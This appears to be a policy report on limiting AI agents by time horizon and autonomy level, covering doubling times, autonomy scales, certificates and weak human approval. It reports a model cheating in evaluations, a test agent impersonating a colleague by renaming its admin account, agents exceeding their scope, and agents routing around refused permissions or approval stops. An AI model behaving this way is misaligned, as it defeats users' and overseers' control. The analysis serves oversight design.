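A limit set above today's best model restricts nobody until a developer reaches it. Until then, governments have time to agree on rules, hire evaluators and build tests. How much time depends on how fast horizons grow and how soon anyone outside the developer learns about the growth.

### From four minutes to a working week

Lee gives METR's figures for GPT-4, o1 and Claude Opus 4.6, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's figure for Opus 4.5. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information's account of the November update by Kinniment and colleagues.

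| Model | Date | 50% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours (8.5 to 55) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
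| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

The series is rougher than it looks. Opus 4.5's figure comes from METR's original suite and Astra's from the new TH2 suite, so some of the difference between them may be due to the tasks. Sol's horizon would be far longer if METR had discarded the runs in which the model cheated. Astra's figure is a round number from press reports and rests mostly on estimates of how long the tasks would take people. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the strongest available models at 30 to 40 hours. That is close to a working week, but Todd extrapolated it from Anthropic's internal capability index and did not measure it separately.

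If a working week is 40 hours, the longest horizon grew about 600-fold, or a little over nine doublings, in three and a half years.

### Why the doubling times differ

METR's doubling times range from about three months to seven.

| Data | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time to grow fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, original study | 7 months | 3.3 times | 14 months |
| Since 2023, January 2026 table | 131 days | 7 times | 9 months |
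| Since 2024, January 2026 table | 89 days | 17 times | 6 months |
| November 2026 update, as Faisal reports it | 3.6 months | 10 times | 7 months |

The estimates differ mainly because growth sped up around 2024, so a trend that includes earlier years is slower. The original study suggested a recent doubling time of three to five months, but the forum post *METR Time Horizons* notes that this estimate rested on only six models. From the January data, the post estimates that horizons doubled every three months for models from 2025 alone, and every four months for 2024 and 2025 together. On either estimate, horizons have recently grown about twice as fast as before.

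Changes to the task suite also affect the measured trend. METR's January revision lowered the horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and raised that of GPT-5, which came out 21 months later. Between the two models, the horizon doubled every 5.2 months on the original suite (4.0 doublings) and every 3.6 months on the revised suite (5.9 doublings). Over all models since 2023, the revision shortened the doubling time from 165 days to 131.

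METR re-tested only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because they would have needed significant changes to the scaffold. Any trend that starts in 2019 therefore has to take its first points from the original suite.

Growth also looks different at different success rates. Opus 4.5 set a record for the 50% horizon, but The Decoder reports that its 80% horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as that of older models. A regulator who watched only the 80% horizon in late 2025 might have concluded that progress had stalled. About half a year later, Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon nearly seven times as long, though it was measured on a different version of the task suite.

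On real work, too, the 50% horizon grows faster than the 80% horizon. If we fit METR's curve to OpenAI's success rates on research tasks in March and October 2026, the 50% horizon rises from 51 minutes to 133, a doubling time of five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, a doubling time of 19 months. Naam's finding that horizons for real work grow slowly therefore depends heavily on his choice of the 80% rate. At 50%, real work is not so far behind the benchmark trend.

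A doubling time of 3.6 months is the best single figure for planning. It comes from the newest and longest tasks, and it is close to the 3.7 months in the series above, where the horizon doubled 3.5 times in the 13 months between GPT-5 and Astra.

### Turning growth into warning time

Let *d* be the doubling time, *H* the longest horizon today and *L* the limit. If growth continues at the same pace, the time until some model reaches the limit is

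*d* · log₂(*L* / *H*)

Suppose Astra's 40 hours is the longest horizon and a treaty sets the limit at 160 hours, or four working weeks. The limit is two doublings away, so the warning time is 7.2 months. Raising the limit to 320 hours would add only 3.6 months. A government that wanted a full year of warning would need a limit of about 400 hours, ten times today's longest horizon.

The formula also gives the time between crossing the limit and reaching a dangerous level. If serious harm becomes likely at twice the limit, a developer that ignores the limit reaches that level 3.6 months after crossing it. An inspectorate would have to detect the breach and stop the developer within that time.

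Measurement error can use up much of the warning. The interval for Mythos Preview, 8.5 to 55 hours, spans 2.7 doublings, or nearly 10 months of growth. If Astra's interval is equally wide, the 7.2 months of warning could be anywhere from 2.4 to 12. A rule that forbids a model once the top of its interval passes 160 hours would take effect at a central estimate of 63 hours, which is only 2.4 months away. If better tests brought the top of the interval down to 1.6 times the central estimate, the rule would take effect at 100 hours, and the warning would be 4.8 months. A consistent error in the human times doesn't affect the warning, provided *L* and *H* come from the same suite.

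Horizons also grow in jumps, when a company finishes a new model. Lee notes that METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. But a jump of that size could take the longest horizon from half the limit to the limit in one release, so a regulator shouldn't expect to see a model at 90% of the limit first.

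### What outsiders learn late

The calculation so far assumes that the regulator knows today's longest horizon, but horizons are published some time after a model's release. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, and METR's update appeared about 11 weeks later, on 20 November. At the current pace, the longest horizon grows by a factor of 1.6 in 11 weeks. OpenAI also released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. METR says that its capacity is limited, so it may measure a model some time after release or not at all.

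Companies also have unreleased models. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that these are more powerful than the public ones, and that the latest acceleration is visible only if one counts them. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems.) METR included unreleased models in its study of Anthropic and found that the company's progress had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

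Outsiders don't know how far a company's internal models are ahead of its public ones. Suppose the lead is three months, and METR publishes its result 2.6 months after the release. The company's best internal model then reached the published horizon 5.6 months ago, so the regulator has only 1.6 of the 7.2 months of warning left, or about seven weeks. To leave the regulator a full year, the limit would have to be about 30 times the published horizon, or nearly 1,200 hours in Astra's case.

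A limit that high may well be above the point where the danger begins. Earlier testing is the better remedy. If evaluators tested each model before the company used it internally, they would recover most of the lost 5.6 months without a higher limit.

### Whether the pace will last

Extrapolations of time horizons can fail quickly. The forum post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a forecast for models that answer without first writing out any reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the forecasters' median prediction was that these horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and they estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. They then tested Astra and estimated its horizon at between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. Even the low end exceeds the 2028 forecast. The estimate is rough because their tasks were barely hard enough to measure Astra, but the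 UK's AI Security Institute also arrived at 30 minutes, using mathematics alone.

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026), the main comparison of possible trends, fitted eight curves to four measures of capability, including METR's 50% horizon on a logarithmic scale. One curve was a straight line, which on that scale means a constant doubling time. The others included pairs of lines, curves that bend upwards, and a hyperbola, which goes to infinity on a definite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, added another data point and repeated the test.

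Three of the four measures, including METR's, showed strong evidence of acceleration. A pair of straight lines predicted these three best, one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several other curves also predicted each measure well, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate precisely.

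The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their training on such conditions, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

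*METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises a company's total training computation by only 18% if it starts at 2% of the total, but makes the total 4.6 times as large if it starts at 40%. Developers could therefore expand it very quickly for a year or two, but after that only about as fast as their supply of chips grows. The post also mentions Ord's view that the gains came mainly from letting models compute for longer when they answer, which would run into a similar constraint.

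No slowdown was visible by November 2026. The doubling time was 3.6 months, almost the same as the 3.5 months that the post began from, though the post's prediction could still come true by the end of 2027. OpenAI's perplexity figures support the explanation but weaken the prediction. Mowshowitz infers from them that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and from training after the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Since GPT-5.3, however, the first stage has been improving again, which could maintain the pace of progress when reinforcement learning no longer can. Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is a measurement artefact.

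AI may also be speeding up its own development. Cotra (2026) warns in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. If they are right, the pace should fall when spending growth slows.

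This dispute affects estimates of how soon models will reach a limit, but not whether a particular model is already over it. The estimates differ much less for a near limit than for a distant one. In the middle row below, the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before (the 10% is arbitrary).

| Future growth | Time to 4 times today's best | Time to 64 times today's best |
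|---|---|---|
| A doubling every 3.6 months | 7.2 months | 21.6 months |
| Each doubling 10% quicker than the last | 6.8 months | 16.9 months |
| A doubling every 7 months | 14 months | 42 months |

The acceleration shortens the warning by 11 days for the near limit and by nearly five months for the distant one. A slowdown to the old pace would roughly double the warning in both cases, but a regulator who counts on a slowdown that doesn't happen will be unprepared when the first model reaches the limit.

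### Whether equal steps in hours are equal steps in ability

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that we can learn anything about how fast AI is improving from the shape of the curve. We can call progress exponential, or one advance larger than another, only if we have a scale on which each step represents the same amount of ability, as each degree Celsius represents the same change in temperature. Lewis argues that no such scale exists for AI.

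Lewis gives the example of the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. The horizon rose by about seven hours, more than in all of AI's history before that, but by only 1.3 doublings, compared with 6.2 from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. He sees no way to tell which description is right. He also doubts that the Epoch Capabilities Index confirms the 2024 acceleration in METR's data. Benchmark designers choose tasks that distinguish between current models, so both measures may be distorted in the same way.

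This is a strong objection to many forecasts, but it matters little for a fixed limit. Lewis accepts that a model with a higher score is usually the better one, and a limit depends only on that ordering. A rule that forbids any agent stronger than Astra on a named suite can work even if nobody can say how much stronger a given agent is. The warning time doesn't depend on equal steps either, because stretching or compressing the vertical axis of METR's chart doesn't change the date when the curve crosses the limit.

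The objection does matter for the margin between the limit and the danger, because two horizons that are far apart in hours may be close in ability, as in the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found. Whoever sets the limit should therefore check how well models just below it do on the dangerous tasks themselves, and lower the limit if those models already come close to succeeding.

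## Grading an agent's autonomy

Autonomy has no unit like the hours used for time horizons, so limiting it requires choosing a scale of levels and deciding which level an agent has reached. Researchers and companies have published several such scales, which differ enough that an agent can be at the top of one and below the top of another.

### From undersea robots to driverless cars

Engineers graded machines by autonomy long before anyone built AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build agents for their own use, traces the practice to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who devised a ten-level scale for remotely controlled undersea robots. At the lowest level, the human does everything. In the middle, the computer proposes an action and carries it out if the human approves or, one level higher, unless the human objects in time.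 At the highest level, the computer chooses its own actions and ignores the human.

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replaced the single grade with four, one each for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system that collects and sorts data by itself but leaves the decision to a person gets high grades for the first two and low grades for the other two. Most scales for AI agents again use a single grade, which hides such differences.

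SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes the best-known scale, which grades driving automation. Its levels depend on who drives, who takes over when something goes wrong, and where the car can operate. At level 3 the car drives itself, but a human must be ready to take over. At level 4 the car handles its own failures, but only in certain conditions, and at level 5 it can drive anywhere. A level 4 grade applies only within those conditions, so it describes the car and its surroundings together.

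### Three scales for AI

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang of the University of Washington, grades an agent's autonomy by the role its design leaves to the user.

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds | Control the user must have | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans, and the agent helps on request | Starting or approving each action | Microsoft Copilot |
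| L2 | Collaborator | Both plan and do parts of the work | Taking over at any point | OpenAI's Operator |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences | Giving detailed feedback | Gemini Deep Research |
| L4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential | Approving or refusing, and setting the conditions for being asked | Devin |
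| L5 | Observer | The agent does everything | An emergency off switch | The AI Scientist |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with one agent that has the same model, tools and computer at every level. A user asks it to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At L1, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises pages on request. At L4, the agent picks its own datasets and contacts the user when it needs a password or wants to confirm the format of the report. At L5, it delivers the report without contacting the user. The user's control declines unevenly across the levels. An L2 user can take over the work at any moment, but an L3 user may only be able to message the agent to ask for changes.

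*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) presents Google DeepMind's scale, which grades autonomy by the role the AI plays. Epoch AI's AL ("automation level") scale for AI research and development is based on how much of a task the AI does.

| Level | DeepMind's scale | AL scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI: a person does everything | AI adds nothing |
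| 1 | Tool: a person controls the task and automates routine parts | AI gives minor help |
| 2 | Consultant: AI has a substantive role, but only when a person calls on it | AI helps more, but less than at AL3 |
| 3 | Collaborator: AI and person work as equals and agree on goals and tasks | AI does large parts under close human direction |
| 4 | Expert: AI leads, and a person guides it or does subtasks | AI does most of the task from a general instruction, and a person supervises |
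| 5 | Agent: AI works fully autonomously | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

The level names are easy to confuse across the two scales. At L3 the "consultant" is the human and the agent runs the project, while at DeepMind's level 2 the "consultant" is the AI, which waits to be asked. A rule that refers to levels therefore has to specify the scale and its edition.

In September 2026, Anthropic used the AL scale for its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research its model Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based the ratings on Slack messages and other work records. Claude led 26% of the work (AL4) in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None was at AL5, which would require Claude to find a problem, decide what to do about it, build a solution,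 test it and deploy it without a human. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk.

These scales grade different things.

| Scale | What receives the grade |
|---|---|
| L1 to L5 | A product: an agent as its developer designed it, in a given environment |
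| DeepMind's 0 to 5 | An interaction: one way for a person and an AI to work together |
| AL0 to AL5 | A task, from which Anthropic calculates a share of its work |

The share of work at a given level can change even if no agent's autonomy does. Suppose a company does 100 research tasks a month and AI leads 26 of them. The company then adds 50 minor experiments because they have become cheap to run, and AI leads them all. AI now leads 76 of 150 tasks, or 51%, though supervision of the original 100 has not changed. A ceiling on the share would forbid the extra experiments even if they were harmless, and a company close to the ceiling could stay under it by giving its staff more small jobs to do by hand.

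Some "autonomy" scales mainly measure skill. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) lists one that ranks agents by the length of the tasks they can do, with a day at level 4 and a week or a month at level 5. GPT-6 Astra, whose horizon is about a working week, would be at level 5 on that scale even if an engineer approved every command it ran. A limit on that kind of autonomy would therefore be a limit on time horizon.

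### Grading from the code

An inspector can grade an agent without running it, by reading the software around the model. Cihon and colleagues tried this on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. Three researchers graded each application's autonomy as low, middle or high on five attributes. They mostly looked for particular settings in the code, such as the one that determines whether an agent asks for human input always, only for the decision to stop, or never.

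| Attribute | Lowest grade | Highest grade | Applications with the highest grade | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limited internet, memory and computing | Internet and the host computer | 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | No set end | 3 | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | Always asks the user | Never asks the user | 7 | 0.65 |
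| Observability | Displays or explanations for the user | No logs | 0 | 0.47 |

The first two attributes describe how much an agent can affect, which Feng and colleagues call agency and keep separate from autonomy. Including them improves a limit meant to prevent harm, because they distinguish an unsupervised calculator from an unsupervised agent that can run any program on the company's computers.

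Kappa measures how far raters agree beyond what chance would produce. If *A* is the share of gradings on which two raters agree, and *C* is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

The score of 0.30 for actions is low partly because eight of the ten applications got the same final grade, so raters would often have agreed by chance. If the individual raters gave each grade about as often as the final results did, *C* is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and a kappa of 0.30 means that they agreed about 78% of the time. The same calculation for orchestration, where the grades were more evenly spread, gives about 80%. Across the five attributes, two raters would have disagreed on between a sixth and a quarter of the grades. That is tolerable for research, but it would lead to many court disputes if a legal limit relied on these grades, especially as the scale had only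 three steps.

Inspecting code can also give a misleading picture of an agent's autonomy. An AutoGen agent set to "always" ask for human input may carry on after a delay if the developer has also given it an automatic reply. An application can have one agent that talks to the user and a dozen others that never do. Cihon and colleagues concede that reading code reveals little about how an agent behaves in a complex environment or adjusts to what its user tells it along the way.

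### Finding the least help that is enough

Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a person or another AI is available to help the agent. The evaluator sets a pass mark, then runs the agent alone. If it passes, it gets L5. If not, the evaluator repeats the test with L4 help, such as approvals, then with L3 advice, and so on until the agent passes. The level at which it first passes is its grade. Grading an L1 agent this way takes five rounds, so an evaluator who already has a guess can start at that level instead.

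The problem is that this grade depends on the agent's skill. The agent from the payroll example has a 50% horizon of eight hours. If its curve in METR's model has a slope of 0.6, about the average on METR's suite, the agent working alone would succeed at about 92% of half-hour tasks and 35% of 16-hour tasks. With a pass mark of 80%, it would get L5 on the short tasks and a lower level on the long ones, even though its permissions are the same for both.

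A weak agent that never asks for help could be graded L2 because it needs a partner to pass the test, but its buyer could still leave it running all night without one. The test measures how much help an agent needs rather than how much supervision it gets, which is what matters for a limit on autonomy. Evaluators could also record what the agent does when it needs the user and the user isn't there. If it stops and waits, its design limits its autonomy, but if it guesses and carries on, a low grade doesn't prevent it from acting unsupervised.

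### Grading from usage logs

The third method is to study what people let agents do. The main example, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), uses data from two sources. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent. In its API, through which other companies' software uses Claude, it can see much more varied work but only one tool call at a time, such as a command to run a program or send an email.

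Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from about 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It rose smoothly, without jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic doubts that better models explain all of the increase. It then fell somewhat, while the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. This is a measure of running time, which evidently depends on the users as well as the agent.

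As users gain experience, they move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more, in about 9% of stretches of work compared with 5% for newcomers. A grade based only on approvals would miss this increase in interruptions.

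Anthropic had Claude score 998,481 tool calls from its API for autonomy and risk, each from 1 to 10. Anthropic gave Claude no fixed criteria for each number and uses the scores only to compare actions. Routine checks on the health of computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. These two examples suggest that autonomy alone does not track danger.

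A human appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Humans appeared to be involved in 87% of the calls for the simplest work but 67% for the most complex, where their involvement is more desirable. These involvement figures are probably too high, since Anthropic's manual checks showed that Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none. The figures may also miss some involvement, because a customer's staff could review the work later without Anthropic seeing it.

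Logs are the only one of these sources that records how much freedom agents have in use, and they are plentiful. A later Anthropic report covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. But a ceiling based on logs would take effect late, because an agent produces logs only once it is in use. The developer also holds the data, and in Anthropic's report the company's own model did the grading.

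### One agent at three settings

Suppose the company with the payroll software tries its agent at three settings. The model, its tools and the job of moving the salary records stay the same.

| Setting | User's role | AL scale |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer plans every step and approves every command | L1 | AL3 |
| The agent plans and works alone, but asks before it changes live salary records | L4 | AL4 |
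| The agent runs overnight and takes no messages; the engineer can read the log or switch it off | L5 | AL4 |

The AL scale doesn't separate the last two settings, because in both the agent does most of the job from a general instruction under some supervision. To reach AL5, the agent would have had to notice that the records needed moving. So Anthropic's statement that Claude has not reached full autonomy in any area of the company's research doesn't rule out agents at L5 inside the company. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also says that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* listed two research systems at L5 in 2025, but the two papers may differ only in their definitions.

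A fourth setting shows how two careful raters could disagree by three levels. The agent plans the whole migration but must ask before each of its 300 commands, and the engineer clicks "yes" 300 times. One rater might grade it L1, the level at which the user approves every action, while another might grade it L4 because approving is all the user does. Cihon and colleagues raise a similar question about an agent that needs approval after every mouse click and one that needs it only after trying several tools, but they leave it open. A rule can avoid the dispute by listing the controls (who plans, which actions need approval, who can take over) without naming roles.

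The word "user" needs the same care. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a user can be another AI. An agent that gets permission for every action from a second agent would count as L1, even if no human were watching. Large fleets of agents already work in a similar way. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents are at work at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automatic monitor checks all their actions before they happen, and in August it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of these reach a human. Staff presumably also look at the work of agents they started. A limit that counts automatic checks as supervision would permit almost anything.

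### What ranks can and cannot do

Autonomy levels are ranks. L4 is above L3, but nobody can say whether the step between them is bigger than the step from L1 to L2, so averages are meaningless. A company with two L3 agents has the same average as a company with one L1 agent and one L5 agent, but only the second has an agent that nobody can redirect. A rule can set a maximum level or cap the number of agents above a level, but it shouldn't rely on arithmetic with the levels.

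The AutoGen grades have the same problem. GPT-Academic, one of the ten applications, can run any code in an open environment with no set end, but it always asks the user. AutoTx has middle grades for everything except human involvement, where it has the highest grade because it never asks. If the three grades count as 1, 2 and 3, GPT-Academic averages 2.4 and AutoTx 2.2, so GPT-Academic looks more autonomous. If only the user's involvement counts, the order is reversed, so the choice of weights determines which application is over the limit.

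*Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents* (2024) grades an agent by its weakest area, so an agent at level 3 in experiments and level 2 in forming hypotheses is a level 2 agent. That rule suits a buyer who wants to know what the agent can be trusted with. A limit on capability should instead use the agent's highest level in any area that matters. Otherwise, an agent could run a laboratory unsupervised and stay under the limit by asking for help with its hypotheses.

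Autonomy levels also give no warning that a limit is near. When the longest time horizon is at a quarter of the limit, a regulator can estimate how long the remaining two doublings will take. A regulator can't make that estimate for an agent at L3 under an L4 limit, and a user may be able to raise the agent to L5 in an afternoon by changing its settings. Unlike a time horizon, an autonomy level therefore can't be assigned to a model by itself. It applies to the model together with its software, permissions and surroundings, so a limit would have to cover all of these. Whether anyone can keep the level down once people have the model is a separate question.

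### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its model, prompts, tools and the environment it works in. A government agency, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company would issue the certificate. It would accompany the agent as a digital document that other developers and agents could read.

To get a certificate, the developer would give the certifier private access to a working agent and an "autonomy case", a written argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. It is modeled on the safety case, in which a developer argues that a system is safe for a stated use. The certifier would run its own tests, then either issue the certificate or send the agent back for changes. A new tool or environment would invalidate the certificate, though a minor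 change might need only a quick review.

For the payroll agent with an L4 certificate, the certifier would check that the agent stops before it changes live salary records, and that it keeps waiting if nobody responds to its request for approval. The certifier would also look for ways the agent could bypass the stop, such as handing the change to a second agent or using a tool that the rule doesn't mention. It should also confirm that the approver is a human and that the customer can't turn off the approval request. If ordinary software enforces the stop, the certifier can check much of this by inspecting the code.

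Certifying an agent's autonomy level is harder if the model itself decides which actions are consequential enough to ask about, which Feng and colleagues recognise as an open problem. The certifier then has to rely on testing the agent in many cases. Even if the agent asks correctly in all 300 independent tests, its true rate of failing to ask could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. An agent that faces 1,000 such decisions a year might therefore make ten of them without permission.

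A certificate also doesn't measure how dangerous an agent is. The same paper compares an L5 agent that can earn money on its own with an L4 agent that can do so once its user clicks "approve", and describes their risks as similar. That is right if the user is willing to click. The risks differ when the user is careful, or when the danger comes from the agent rather than the user. Certificates would therefore do more against accidents and loss of control than against misuse, where the attacker gives the approvals.

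## Restricting the autonomy of a skilled model in use

A limit on autonomy is attractive because it might not reduce a model's skill. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, making a very capable agent ask before each action or letting a weak one run unattended on simple, well-defined jobs.

In practice, users sometimes give a skilled model less autonomy than it could handle. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that this was true of Claude Code, and it calls the gap a "deployment overhang". But people tend to give an agent more freedom as it gets better, so low autonomy is unlikely to last unless someone enforces it. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's staff doubled, while the average number of times they intervened in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

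### What each restriction limits

| Restriction | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | Actions that no human has decided on | Anything the approver accepts without reading |
| Few tools and narrow permissions | What the agent can reach and change | Harm inside the permitted area |
| A cap on steps, spending or running time | How long a mistake can continue | Harm in the first few steps |
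| No work without a user present | Unattended work, such as overnight runs | Anything too fast for the user to follow |

An example in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows how differently these restrictions work. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent, which was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and 98 actions, but only renaming the account and sending the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent.

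Both changes came before the waiting, so they fell within roughly the first 17 actions. A cap of 20 actions would have ended the pointless waiting but prevented neither change. Without administrator rights, the agent couldn't have renamed the account. A person who had to approve the new name would probably have refused if they had read the request.

Narrow permissions limit how much an agent can affect rather than its autonomy, but they are still useful as part of a limit on autonomy because, like caps, they work when nobody is paying attention. However, an agent can still do unwanted things with the permissions it has. Agents exceeded their authorised scope in 2026, and 51% of the 203 developers surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) had stepped in because an agent changed more than they had requested. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds that when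 a user refuses permission, agents look for another way to do the task, which is often helpful but can defeat the purpose of the refusal. A permission rule should therefore forbid an effect, such as changing live salary records, and not just one command that produces it.

A rule that a user must be present would prevent valuable unattended work. The self-driving company Nuro, for example, runs research agents overnight and reviews their work in the morning. The rule would also achieve less than it seems to. If an agent works five times as fast as a person and the user runs four agents at once, the agents do the equivalent of 20 hours of human work in each hour the user is present.

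### Why a time cap does not cap task length

METR found that agents typically work several times faster than people, so a cap on running time allows tasks that would take a person longer than the cap. With a one-hour cap, an agent working at five times human speed could finish a task that takes a person five hours. Limiting it to tasks that take a person one hour would require a 12-minute cap, and the right cap would differ between models and between kinds of task.

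The figure would also change if a developer made the same model faster. Anthropic offers a mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that produces text 2.5 times as fast. If the agent spent all its time producing text, the one-hour cap would then allow tasks of up to 12.5 hours. A user can also get around a cap by saving the agent's work and starting a new run.

Telling an agent how long to work is even less reliable. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this in *AgentTime* on 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks. They replaced the benchmarks' own time limits with an instruction to work on the task "for a full" period, ranging from about a minute to 60 hours. Each agent had one run at each of three requested times per task, each typically four times as long as the one before. A timer that the agents couldn't see or change measured how long they worked.

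| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical error, as a factor | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex | 63% | 1.18 | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex | 39% | 1.77 | 5.0 times |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 2.86 | 1.9 times |

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, however long it was told to work. It overran 79% of the shortest time requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest. The gap between Fable and Astra is mainly due to the models, since it persisted when the researchers ran each model in the other company's scaffold. The scaffold also had some effect. On a smaller set of tasks, Astra was on time in 61% of runs in Codex but only 27% in Claude Code.

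The instruction asked for a full period but set no maximum, so an agent that overran was not breaking a limit. Still, Astra, the best of the three at keeping time, overran its shortest request on 167 of the 222 tasks, usually by a little. A time cap needs a timer outside the agent that ends the run. The researchers used one as a backstop, set at twice the longest request for each task, and 41 runs reached it.

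Even an enforced cap might restrict very little. The longest request for a task was typically 16 times the shortest, but the agent scored the same at both on nearly two thirds of tasks, and higher at the longest on only about a quarter. Only four tasks had requests longer than 8.3 hours. The cap would matter more for open-ended work, where an agent can keep improving its result.

Running time is also a poor measure of how much an agent has done alone. Of the 158 Astra runs whose transcripts the researchers could classify, the agent explicitly slept after appearing to finish in 14 and re-checked earlier work in 74. A regulator who treated long runs as evidence of autonomous work would count the time spent sleeping as work.

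### How people approve requests

Feng and colleagues' argument relies most on required approval, which works only if somebody reads the requests. They acknowledge "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem, and measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest it is common.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests they see. This proves little by itself, since most requests are harmless. Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through a coding session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, though approving it had no effect. Only 13.6% of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

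The payroll agent must ask before each of its 300 commands. Suppose one command is dangerous and equally likely to come at any point. If the engineer catches a dangerous command 17% of the time in the first 50 requests and 5% of the time after that, the chance of stopping it is about 7%. Cutting the requests to 50 would raise that chance only to 17%, so asking less often isn't enough.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also justifying a change to its product. The other evidence is less striking but supports the same conclusion.

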